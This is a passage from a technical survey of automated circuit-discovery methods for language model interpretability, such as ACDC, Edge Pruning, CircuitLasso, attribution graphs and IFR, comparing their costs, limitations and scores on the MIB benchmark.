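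Counterfactual prompts are usually the hardest part to supply. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that a prompt and its counterfactual have to match token by token at all but a few positions, which may be impossible for more general behaviours. For example, "Colosseum" is four tokens long in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, so its replacement would have to be too. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, say this requirement has largely confined circuit discovery to a few standard tasks. Their library, CircuitKIT, can generate counterfactuals by swapping a name for another of the same type, and by default discards pairs of unequal length.

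Li and Janson instead replace a component's output with the constant that damages the task least. They argue that other replacements remove the component's information and can also give later components false information. If a head writes that the repeated name is "John", for example, substituting its output from another prompt may pass "Tom" to later heads as the repeated name. For the median component on IOI, the best constant did only 11% as much damage as setting the output to zero, and 33% as much as using its average. Most of the damage those two methods measured therefore came from the replacement values rather than the loss of information.

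Component rankings from the best constants had a correlation of 0.91 with those from counterfactual prompts. But the constants require training, and on *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, searches that used counterfactual activations still found better circuits.

### Testing edges one at a time

ACDC, the search that Conmy and colleagues introduced, starts with the whole graph and works from the output back to the input. At each node it disables one incoming edge at a time and measures how much the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ rises. If the rise is below a threshold τ, the edge stays disabled. Suppose τ is 0.010 and the divergence is 0.020. Disabling one edge raises it to 0.024, so ACDC discards that edge. Disabling the next raises it from 0.024 to 0.060, so ACDC restores that edge to the circuit.

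Like ACDC, IFR works backwards with a threshold called τ, but its threshold is the minimum share an edge must contribute to a vector, and IFR doesn't test whether removing the edge changes the prediction. ACDC does, which makes its edges more meaningful but also makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If either of two heads can copy "Mary" to the output, disabling the first changes little, so ACDC drops it. Disabling the second then has a large effect, so the circuit contains only the head tested later. Conmy and colleagues found one case where the order affected their results.

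On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. It was less reliable in other tests. On two tiny transformers that run known programs, it did poorly when it replaced the activations on disabled edges with counterfactual ones, but it recovered one of the two circuits perfectly when it set them to zero. On the IOI task, it did worse when its metric was the logit difference instead of the KL divergence.

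ACDC's main limitation is speed, because it has to test every edge. Seth and colleagues' version took 3,322 seconds, including evaluation, on 256 IOI examples in GPT-2 small, compared with 87 seconds for EAP-IG. CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code, has 3.88 million edges, about 120 times as many as GPT-2 small, and each run of the model takes roughly 110 times as much computation. At this rate, a full search would take more than a year on the same hardware.

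CircuitKIT also includes an experimental algorithm called eap-ifr, which Seth and colleagues have tried only on GPT-2 and the IOI task. It belongs to the edge attribution patching family and needs paired prompts, so it differs from the IFR method that Ferrando and Voita published.

### Learning which edges to keep

Instead of testing edges separately, a program can learn a mask for all of them at once. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, give each edge from component $j$ to component $i$ a number $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, so that component $i$ receives

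$$\sum_{j}\big(z_{ji}\,y_j+(1-z_{ji})\,\tilde y_j\big)$$

Here $y_j$ is what component $j$ writes on the original prompt and $\tilde y_j$ is what it writes on the counterfactual prompt. The edge carries $y_j$ when $z=1$ and $\tilde y_j$ when $z=0$. Edge Pruning freezes the model's weights and trains the masks to keep the predictions close to the original while pushing most $z$ values to 0. It then rounds each mask to 0 or 1.

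Edge Pruning trains its masks together, so unlike EAP, which scores each edge separately, it can account for edges that matter only in combination. On a varied version of IOI in GPT-2 small, it matched the next-best method with 2.65 times fewer edges. However, it needs more memory than an ordinary transformer, which stores only the running sum in the residual stream. In Edge Pruning, every component can receive a different mixture of earlier outputs, so the program has to store each output separately.

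Bhaskar and colleagues scaled the method to CodeLlama-13B using 32 H100 GPUs. They looked for circuits that evaluate expressions made of "True", "False", "and", "or" and "not", once with an instruction in the prompt and once with worked examples. Each circuit used about 1,500 edges, less than 0.04% of the total, and matched the full model's performance. The larger circuit contained 62.7% of the smaller one's edges, and the circuit found with worked examples also did well when the prompt gave the instruction instead. IFR couldn't have produced this finding on its own, because it doesn't show whether the edges in a route are enough to reproduce the model's performance.

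Uniform gradient sampling, also by Li and Janson, learns a probability of keeping each edge. During training it sets some edges to random mixtures of their normal and replacement values and adjusts the probabilities using the gradients at those mixtures. It can use learned constants as replacements, though *MIB* ran it with counterfactuals. Li and Janson tested it on GPT-2 small.

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, avoid counterfactuals by replacing part of each output with random noise:

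$$\hat h_i=\lambda_i h_i+(1-\lambda_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

The noise $\epsilon_i$ has the same mean and variance as the component's real output $h_i$ across a batch of prompts. Training lowers the weights $\lambda_i$ where this doesn't change the model's predictions much, and components with high weights form the circuit. In Seth and colleagues' test on GPT-2 small, this took 63 seconds including evaluation. The largest model Bian and colleagues tried was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.2 million edges.

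Their method still partly depends on a comparison. If a head writes the same vector on every prompt in the batch, the noise that replaces it equals that vector, so $\lambda_i$ can fall to zero without changing the model's output. The search would therefore drop a head whose output never varies within the dataset, even if the answer depends on it. Patching also misses components that behave alike on both prompts. IFR would keep such a head if its vector were large enough.

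### Regression without interventions

CircuitLasso doesn't disable anything. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, record activations on many prompts and predict each component's activation from those of earlier components. A penalty on the size of the coefficients sets most of them to zero, and those that remain become the edges:

$$\hat A=\arg\min_A \lVert X-A^{\top}X\rVert_F^2+\lambda\lVert A\rVert_1$$

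$X$ contains the recorded activations, and $A$ contains the coefficients of the edges, which can only run from earlier to later components. If, across prompts, a feature's activation rises by 2 whenever an earlier feature's activation rises by 1, the edge between them gets a coefficient of about 2.

On 17 tasks in small transformers whose circuits are known, CircuitLasso took 16.3 seconds on average, compared with 49.1 for EAP-IG, and made about as many errors (3.16 wrong or missing edges per circuit, against 2.98). In GPT-2 small, Yin and colleagues used the method on 8,551 sentences to trace links between sparse autoencoder features over several layers. On Gemma-2-9B, they used it only to select features in a single layer, so this isn't evidence that it can find a multi-layer circuit in a model of that size.

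CircuitLasso, like IFR, relies on observation. But an IFR edge stands for a vector that one node added to another in a particular run, while CircuitLasso's edges come from regression coefficients, which may only reflect that two activations rise and fall together. In GPT-2 small, CircuitLasso linked a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues consider this link spurious and suggest that the two concepts often occur in the same sentences.

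The table lists the largest model in each method's published tests.

| Method | What the user supplies | Main work | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Task prompts, counterfactuals, metric | One test per edge | GPT-2 small |
| Edge Pruning | Task prompts, counterfactuals | Training a mask per edge | CodeLlama-13B |
| Uniform gradient sampling | Task prompts, with counterfactuals or learned constants | Training a probability per edge | GPT-2 small |
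| IBCircuit | Task prompts | Training a noise level per component or edge | GPT-2 XL |
| CircuitLasso | Many prompts | One run per prompt, then regression | GPT-2 small; Gemma-2-9B for one layer |
| IFR | One prompt | One run | Qwen2.5-32B, for rankings |

### Circuits in 70-billion-parameter models

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) had already studied by hand how a much larger model, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Logit attribution, attention maps and activation patching all worked at that size and identified a small set of attention heads and FFNs that produce the answer. Some of the heads attend to the correct letter and copy it to the output.

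Explaining these heads was harder than finding them. They seemed partly to use a feature meaning "the $n$th item in a list". This feature explained what the heads did with the usual labels A to D, but only part of what they did when Lieberum and colleagues replaced those labels with random letters. The study remains useful because it separates two scaling problems that people often treat as one. The computation was manageable at 70 billion parameters in 2023, but finding a description that held up on slightly different prompts was not.

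*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) reports extracting circuits from Llama-70B automatically. The method trains sparse features for each layer, links them by multiplying gradients and activations, and groups the features into clusters. A second neural network then predicts which clusters belong to the circuit, so the search can skip the rest. The reported Llama-70B circuit for addition modulo 113 has 347 nodes and 8,923 edges, and keeps 82% of the model's accuracy.

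There are two reasons to doubt this result. First, Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits leave out attention. A model needs attention to combine two numbers at different positions, so either the test left the model's attention running or the circuit couldn't have done the addition. Second, they report accuracy only as a fraction of the full model's, without giving the full model's score. This matters because GPT-2 small, which they also tested, probably can't do addition modulo 113 without special training.

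Other details can't be right as stated:

- They describe features with frequencies "corresponding to divisors of 113", but 113 is prime.
- They report an exhaustive search of GPT-2 small that took four hours. Checking every subset of just 50 nodes in that time would mean testing about 78 billion circuits per second, and their dictionaries have thousands of features per layer. The method also relies on exhaustive searches to train the network that guides it.
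- The Llama-70B search takes 28,400 seconds (about 8 hours) in one table and 28.4 hours in another. The two tables agree for the smallest models, so this looks like an error and not a difference in what they timed.

The reference list also credits Edge Pruning to the wrong people. Uddin and colleagues share their code only on request, so others can't easily check which of these problems are writing errors. Until someone reproduces the result, CodeLlama-13B is a much safer example of how far automated circuit discovery has scaled.

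### Graphs of features

All these methods except CircuitLasso mostly work with heads and FFNs, and knowing that an FFN mattered doesn't reveal what it did. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses transcoders to split FFNs into more meaningful parts. A transcoder is a separate network trained to imitate an FFN. It reads the same input, turns on a few features, and adds up one vector per active feature to approximate the FFN's output. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. In the paper's version, a feature can write to several later layers as well as its own.

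To explain one prediction, they replace the FFNs with transcoders and hold the attention weights and normalisation at their values from the run. They also add an error node wherever the transcoders' output differs from the FFN's, so that the modified model gives exactly the original output on that prompt. Everything between two features is now linear, and the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

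$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,(d_s\,J\,e_t)$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of feature $s$, $d_s$ the vector it writes, $J$ the fixed map through attention and the residual stream, and $e_t$ the direction that feature $t$ reads. The edges entering a feature add up to its input, apart from constants. The result is called an attribution graph. Its edges do for every feature what direct logit attribution does for the output token.

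In the earlier example, if a later feature reads only the second coordinate of $(4,3)$, the "Mary" term has the strongest edge to that feature, even though IFR ranks the old residual vector higher. Attribution graphs therefore avoid the drift towards dominant vectors that can occur over several layers of an IFR route.

| | IFR route | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Node | Vector at one token after a block | Active feature, input token, error or output token |
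| Label | Layer and position | Description of the feature |
| Edge | Share of the vector, never negative | Amount added to the feature's input, positive or negative |
| Attention | Fixed weights, one sub-edge per head | Fixed weights, with heads merged into the edges |
| FFN | One term | Many features and an error node |
| Depends on the chosen output | No | Yes |
| What it leaves unexplained | Contents of each vector, edges below τ | Errors, why heads attended where they did |
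| Training needed first | None | Transcoders for the whole model |

The error nodes can seriously limit tracing. Suppose an FFN writes $(2,3)$ and the active features add up to $(1.5,3)$. The error node then supplies the missing $(0.5,0)$. The graph correctly shows how this remainder affects later features, but not what caused it, so tracing stops there. Without error nodes, Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoders for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original model only about half the time.

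IFR has no reconstruction error because it uses the model's own vectors. Its search can continue below an FFN because it treats the FFN as a single unit. As a result, a route for "Mary" can show that an FFN changed the vector at the second "John", but not whether the FFN responded to a name, a repetition or something else. Both methods also hold attention weights fixed, so neither explains why a head attended to "Mary".

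After the transcoders are trained, each attribution graph still requires a backward pass for every feature it explains, and the full graph is usually too large to read. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add up each node's influence on the output along all paths, as CAGE does for sentences, and remove the weakest nodes. They then group related features by hand and test the groups by intervention. They applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose size Anthropic hasn't published. In a 2025 companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

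Anthropic has since lowered its expectations of explaining a model completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey wrote that a full account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team would concentrate on safety work that could be useful sooner. The team has made more progress with tools that translate a model's activations into text, but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The team had far more resources for this work than most researchers, so its decision is some evidence that better transcoders alone won't soon give a complete explanation. It is weaker evidence about whether partial graphs, including IFR's, are useful.

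### One circuit per task

Two studies from May 2026 cast doubt on two assumptions behind most circuit searches: that a model handles all prompts for a task in the same way, and that it handles different tasks in different ways.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They used EAP-IG to select the top 10% of heads and FFNs for each of 1,000 prompts per task. They defined a task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of its prompts. They then repeated the experiment with individual FFN neurons.

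| Unit | Share of a prompt's components that are in the task's circuit (median) | Extra accuracy lost by disabling a task's own circuit instead of another's |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole FFNs | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| FFN neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

The circuits of heads and FFNs were consistent from prompt to prompt, but disabling the circuit for one task damaged the other tasks about as much. The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but changed from prompt to prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits of heads and FFNs shared 17 components, 14 of which were whole FFNs. Removing an entire FFN is likely to damage almost any task, so the lack of specificity in these circuits is less surprising.

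In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, circuits of sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neuron circuits, so using features didn't solve the problem. The choice of method also had a large effect. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (components in both circuits divided by components in either), while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A circuit found with one of these methods may therefore reflect the method as much as the task.

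Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a search could detect that a dataset mixed different mechanisms. They combined addition problems with entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in each box and then names the object in one of them. In the table, 1 means a circuit matches the full Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0 means it does no better than having no circuit.

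| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed prompts was faithful to both tasks, and 98% of its edges also appeared in at least one of the two separate circuits. A researcher could not have told from its score that it combined two mechanisms.

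A circuit can also fail to carry over between variants of a single task. Rai and colleagues made variants of each task, for example by adding a third person to IOI, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. Both circuits worked on each other's variant in only 43 pairs. Only one of the two did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. One circuit in Qwen2.5-7B had a faithfulness of 0.93 when the question was about the first object in a list but only 0.27 when it was about the eighth.

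This doesn't prove that every failed transfer involves a separate mechanism. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges, so some may have missed edges that both variants use. The median edge overlap was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both, which isn't a large difference.

Li and Subramani found task circuits nearly interchangeable, while Rai and colleagues found that they transferred badly. These results can both hold because Li and Subramani removed circuits, whereas Rai and colleagues kept only the circuit. If two tasks share most of their FFNs, removing either circuit damages both tasks, but the edges for addition alone still aren't enough for the model to find an object in a box.

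Rai and colleagues blame the problem on averaging edge scores over a dataset before choosing a circuit. IFR computes a separate route for each prediction, so it doesn't need to average. But nearly all the findings about IFR components come from averages. Ferrando and Voita reported how often each head appeared in IOI routes, and Hakimi and colleagues counted a head if it was in more than 10% of the relevant routes.

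Frequencies like these can hide the same mixture. Suppose a model solves half of a set of prompts with head A and the other half with head B, so each head appears in 50% of the routes. The frequencies would be the same if both heads were active on one half of the prompts and neither on the other. A 10% cut-off gives a circuit containing A and B in both cases, although no prompt in the first case uses both.

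IFR users can avoid this because they still have the separate routes and can check which heads occur together. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts before looking for circuits, and they tested this by clustering the EAP-IG scores of individual prompts. The clustering separated different tasks completely and also put the two variants in different clusters for all 7 pairs whose circuits failed in both directions. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits weren't consistently better separated than those from a random split.

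Clustering IFR routes would take less compute and wouldn't require counterfactuals, but nobody seems to have tested whether the clusters would correspond to mechanisms. They might not, since IFR's scores don't depend on the answer. When Ferrando and Voita mapped the scores of 1,056 components in Llama 2-7B, the clearest groups were parts of speech. A set of IOI sentences could therefore split by the word before the answer rather than by the mechanism that produced the name.

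A single route can combine several mechanisms. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda found in 2024 that models recall facts by adding up contributions from several independent mechanisms, each of which favours the right answer. An IFR route for such a prediction would include all of them if they passed the threshold, but the graph would not separate them.

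## Routes tested against interventions

The main test of IFR by intervention is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025. One of its two tracks compares methods for finding circuits. IFR was a baseline in that track and did poorly. For IOI in the largest model tested, IFR's circuits were worse than random circuits.

### How the benchmark scores a circuit

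The circuit track has four tasks: IOI, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy and a challenge part. The colour questions state the answer in the prompt, so the model only has to find the matching letter. The four public models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Not every model can do every task, which leaves 11 task-model pairs.

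Each prompt comes with a fixed counterfactual. For IOI, a third name replaces the second mention of the repeated one, so "John gave a drink to" might become "Bob gave a drink to". For arithmetic, both numbers change. The evaluation sets every edge outside the circuit to its value on the counterfactual prompt and measures $m$, the logit of the correct answer minus that of an alternative. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

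$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, in which every edge carries its counterfactual value. A circuit scores 1 if it produces the same logit difference as the full model and 0 if it does no better than the empty circuit.

This value depends on the circuit's size, and methods differ in how many edges they tend to select. Mueller and colleagues therefore build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarise the resulting curve in two ways. If $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges,

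$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when the circuits favour the right answer more strongly, even if they favour it more than the full model does. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is zero when circuits of every size match the full model, so lower is better.

Even a useless ranking scores a CMD below 1, because the largest circuit is the full model, so the curve ends at 1. If the circuits recover nothing until they contain half the edges, and the curve then rises from 0 to 1 over the second half, the CMD is about 0.75 and the CPR about 0.25, which is close to what random rankings score. A CMD well above 0.75 with a low CPR means that some circuits did worse than the empty one.

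### Turning IFR into a ranking of edges

The benchmark needs one ranking of edges per task, while IFR gives a separate graph for each prompt. Mueller and colleagues kept IFR's formula but used a different graph, in which the nodes are the model's heads and FFNs and direct edges run from earlier components to later ones. They score each edge by comparing the earlier component's output with the whole vector that the later component reads.

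They then build the circuit by greedy search, starting from the logits and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into the current circuit until the circuit reaches the required size. IFR needs this search because its importances add up to one at every node, which makes them hard to compare between nodes. For the other methods, they could take the top edges.

Greedy search keeps the circuit connected but doesn't fully solve that problem. In GPT-2 small, the final vector is the sum of 157 terms, so edges into the logits have an average importance of about 0.006. A head in the second layer reads the sum of only 14 terms, so its incoming edges average 0.07. The search could therefore add an edge supplying 10% of a barely relevant early head's input before one supplying 5% of the final vector. In ordinary IFR, both edges would pass a threshold of 0.04 and their order wouldn't matter.

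The adapted method also has one node per component for the whole prompt, whereas a route has separate nodes for each token. Merging the positions makes the search less selective, because a head may matter at the second "John" but not at "store". A poor score on the benchmark is therefore stronger evidence against using IFR's importance measure to rank components than against its routes.

### IFR's scores

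The table gives the CMD on the public test set. EAP-IG-inputs, the version of EAP-IG that moves the input embeddings from one prompt to the other, was the best method overall. The EAP column shows edge attribution patching with each component's average activation in place of its counterfactual activation.

| Task and model | Random | IFR | EAP with averages | EAP-IG-inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
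| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 2B | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 2B | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
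| ARC easy, Gemma-2 2B | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| ARC easy, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| ARC challenge, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that IFR is significantly better than random in most cases. It beats random for eight of the 11 pairs, but by only 0.02 and 0.03 in two of them. Its clear successes are arithmetic, IOI in GPT-2 small, and multiple choice in Llama-3.1.

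IFR's CPR adds little to its CMD. For nine of the 11 pairs, the CPR equals one minus the CMD, as it must when both measures use the same circuits and no circuit favours the right answer more than the full model does. The circuits are the same because IFR's scores are never negative, so ranking edges by value (for CPR) or by magnitude (for CMD) gives the same order. For arithmetic, the CPR of 0.89 and the CMD of 0.22 sum to more than one, so some circuits must have exceeded the full model.

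The other exception is IOI in Llama-3.1, where the CPR is 0.09. If both scores come from the same circuits, the CMD should be at least 0.91, so one of the two published numbers is probably wrong. On the private test set, which has different names and objects, the scores are 0.89 and 0.11, which are consistent with each other. They also imply that some of IFR's circuits did worse than the empty circuit. A possible reason is that Llama-3.1, like GPT-2 small, has heads that make the right name less likely in IOI. IFR can't distinguish these heads from helpful ones because its scores have no sign.

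Most of IFR's other scores are almost the same on both test sets, but for ARC challenge the CMD improved from 0.76 on the public set to 0.53 on the private one. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because both sets have 586 questions from the same source and EAP-IG-inputs had a CMD of 0.22 on each. However, the CPR of EAP-IG-inputs on this task dropped from 0.98 to 0.31, so something else may have differed between the runs. Neither ARC challenge result seems reliable enough to use as evidence about IFR.

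Mueller and colleagues also tested the methods on a fifth model whose circuit they knew. Following an earlier benchmark called InterpBench, they trained a transformer with six layers and four heads per layer to perform IOI using a specified circuit. They scored each method by the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen edge in the circuit above a randomly chosen edge outside it. IFR scored 0.71, the same as EAP-IG-inputs. The best method, EAP-IG-activations, scored 0.81, and random rankings scored 0.44.

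This is IFR's best result relative to other methods, but it comes from one tiny model. The InterpBench scores also look noisy. Random rankings should average 0.5, but exact activation patching of every edge scored only 0.28. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of its low score. I wouldn't put much weight on a difference of a few hundredths, though IFR's lead over random is probably real.

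### Size, architecture or task

On IOI, IFR gets worse with each increase in model size, but this is weaker evidence against tracing routes in large models than it seems. By far the largest decline in performance is between GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where the CMD rises from 0.42 to 0.69. These two models differ in normalisation, the handling of word order and the FFNs as well as in size. After this step, IFR is already close to random, so the differences among the three remaining models are mostly differences between failed rankings.

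Gemma-2 also has a second normalisation after each block, and the models differ in their training data. The benchmark has only one model of each size, so it can't separate these factors. Running IFR on several sizes of one model family, such as GPT-2 small to GPT-2 XL, would be a much better test.

IFR's performance doesn't show the same decline on multiple choice. It scores 0.60 in Qwen-2.5, 0.62 in Gemma-2 and 0.48 in Llama-3.1, although the test set has only 50 questions. Its best (lowest) score, 0.22, is on arithmetic in Llama-3.1, the largest model. So IFR's score can still be useful in a model as large as Llama-3.1, and the task seems to matter at least as much as the model.

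The counterfactuals might explain part of the difference between tasks. In IOI, only one name changes, so most of what the components write is the same on both prompts. Many high-importance edges will therefore carry nearly the same vector on both prompts, and including them in the circuit gains nothing. In arithmetic, both numbers change, so components that write a lot about the numbers also carry much of the difference between the prompts, and a measure of size can find them. This is only a guess, but one could test it by scoring the same IFR rankings for IOI with counterfactuals that replace all the names.

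### Whether the benchmark was fair to IFR

Unlike IFR, EAP-IG-inputs finds circuits using the same kind of counterfactual prompts that the benchmark uses to test them, and it targets the logit difference that the benchmark measures. One could argue that the comparison mainly rewards this match. Mueller and colleagues themselves expected methods that use counterfactual activations to do better because the benchmark also uses counterfactuals to test circuits.

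The EAP results give a rough estimate of how much of EAP's advantage over IFR comes from the counterfactual prompts. EAP still beats IFR for all 11 pairs when it uses average activations as replacements instead of activations from those prompts. On IOI in GPT-2 small, CMD is 0.03 for EAP with counterfactuals, 0.29 for EAP with averages and 0.42 for IFR, so the counterfactuals account for about two thirds of the gap between EAP and IFR. In Llama-3.1, the corresponding scores are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.83, so the counterfactuals account for hardly any of the gap. The rest could come from EAP's use of the logit difference, IFR's importance measure or the greedy search.

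The other part of the reply is that IFR includes generic components, such as the heads in GPT-2 small's IOI routes that do the same work whether or not a name repeats. A full account of a prediction arguably should include them. But they don't raise the benchmark score, because their activations hardly change between the two prompts, and they take up edges that a circuit could have used for something else.

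But this can't fully explain the scores, since the benchmark also tests very large circuits. A ranking could be so full of generic edges that its circuits recover nothing with 20% of the model's edges but everything with 50%. Its CMD would be about 0.35. IFR scores worse than that for every pair except arithmetic. So in most cases, either the smaller circuits did worse than empty ones, or even the half of the model's edges that IFR ranked highest wasn't enough to match the full model, which would mean IFR hadn't located much.

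*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct way to separate generic components from specific ones. The method is to patch a circuit's components, measure the damage to the task, and subtract the average damage that the same patching does to other tasks. The paper did not test IFR, but a ranking full of generic heads should score poorly on this measure, because patching those heads would also damage other tasks.

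Vaidyanathan and colleagues also address self-repair, which Ferrando and Voita gave as a reason to avoid interventions altogether. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, ordinary patching gives the backup name mover heads a larger effect (0.74) than the primary ones (0.14), because the backups take over when the primary heads are missing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues hold randomly chosen later components at their original values during the patch, so that these can't compensate. The primary heads then have the larger effect (1.16, against 0.60 for the backups). Interventions can therefore still be useful despite self-repair if they are designed carefully.

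### Newer entries

IFR's scores in the original paper seem to be the only ones published on the benchmark. For a competition based on it, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, considered including IFR in a combination of several methods. They found it clearly weaker than EAP-IG-inputs and left it out, though they give no figures. The team included Ahmad Dawar Hakimi, who had used IFR to study OLMo-7B, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain their finding.

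In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. Mondorf and colleagues got the best CPR scores by combining three versions of EAP with Edge Pruning. Their method averaged 1.83 over the three required pairs on the private test set, compared with 1.59 for EAP-IG-inputs. Both had an average CMD of 0.03, which leaves almost no room for improvement. The CPR table mislabels the older methods' public-set scores as private.

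Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the EAP-IG scores and changed how they selected edges. When they resampled the training prompts, the scores of 9.1% of the edges for IOI in GPT-2 small changed sign. Dropping such edges raised the CPR in most of their validation tests. They also replaced the greedy search with an exact optimiser, which found circuits with much higher total scores, but these weren't much more faithful. The main limit for EAP-IG therefore seems to be the edge scores. The same may be true of IFR, although its scores are harder to compare between nodes, so a better search could help it more.

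Later methods have reached much higher CPR. In 2025, *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* reported the best results at the time, using gradients that account for a form of self-repair within attention. When one attention score falls, the softmax function shifts weight to other tokens, which can hide the first token's importance. By September 2026, the method in *Matryoshka attribution* led the leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. This method learns to rank edges. Each training step draws a random circuit size and adjusts the edges' scores so that the top-ranked edges at that size give a large logit difference. The method therefore trains on nearly the same quantity that CPR measures.

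### Doubts about the measures

A CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits' logit differences are, on average, more than five times as large as the full model's, when both are measured relative to the empty circuit. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. Such a circuit might help improve performance, but it poorly describes what the model does.

The paper that introduced this method criticises CPR for two reasons. First, the logit difference has no upper limit, so a huge value at one circuit size can hide failures at others. Second, the benchmark tests many small circuits but weights them by the width of the interval they cover, so all circuits with up to 10% of the edges together make up a tenth of the area. Vaidyanathan and colleagues make the same two points. On the public test set, their method beat the released circuits of the leaderboard's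 top method on CMD, which penalises overshooting.

These problems change the order of the leading methods, but IFR does poorly on both measures. Giving small circuits more weight probably wouldn't help IFR, because its scores for IOI in the three newer models are already close to those of an empty circuit.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise a deeper objection. Replacing everything outside a circuit gives the components inside it inputs they would never get in a normal run. A circuit might therefore score well because it works with those unusual inputs, even if it doesn't match the model's mechanism. To test this, they swapped some components of published circuits for others and compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They checked whether the circuit with the better faithfulness score also matched the full model's answers more often on new prompts.

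For IOI, the score favoured the worse circuit in 6.1% of pairs when the replacements came from other prompts, and in 24.7% when they were averages. For greater-than, Geng and colleagues found that the share rose from 4.4% with activations from other prompts to 53.4% with zeros. Among circuits found by four search methods, the score was wrong in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, even with replacements from other prompts. Geng and colleagues then restored some of the original signals in 100 persistent errors, which reversed 96 of them.

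Their yardstick was also agreement with the full model when everything outside the circuit is replaced, so it can't reveal an error that affects both measurements in the same way. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust small differences in faithfulness. IFR's gap to EAP-IG-inputs isn't small, and for IOI in GPT-2 small, with replacements taken from other prompts, picking the wrong circuit typically lost only 2.75 percentage points of agreement.

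### Three different verdicts

Jantsch and colleagues found that IFR ranked input tokens worse than chance on some tasks, while Pan and colleagues found it a strong baseline for locating information in long prompts. All three groups used the same importance formula but applied it to different things.

| | *MIB* | Jantsch and colleagues | Pan and colleagues, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What IFR ranks | Edges between heads and FFNs | Tokens in a short prompt, passage or review | Tokens in a 1,024-token prompt |
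| From scores to ranking | Greedy search from the logits | Not specified | Sum over layers, average over answer tokens |
| Intervention | Counterfactual activations on excluded edges | Zeroed token embeddings | Masked tokens, 5% at a time |
| Measure | Difference between two answers' logits | Probability of the correct answer | Source tokens found; probability of the model's own text |
| Result for IFR | Weak, near random for several pairs | Below random on some tasks, above on others | Strong |

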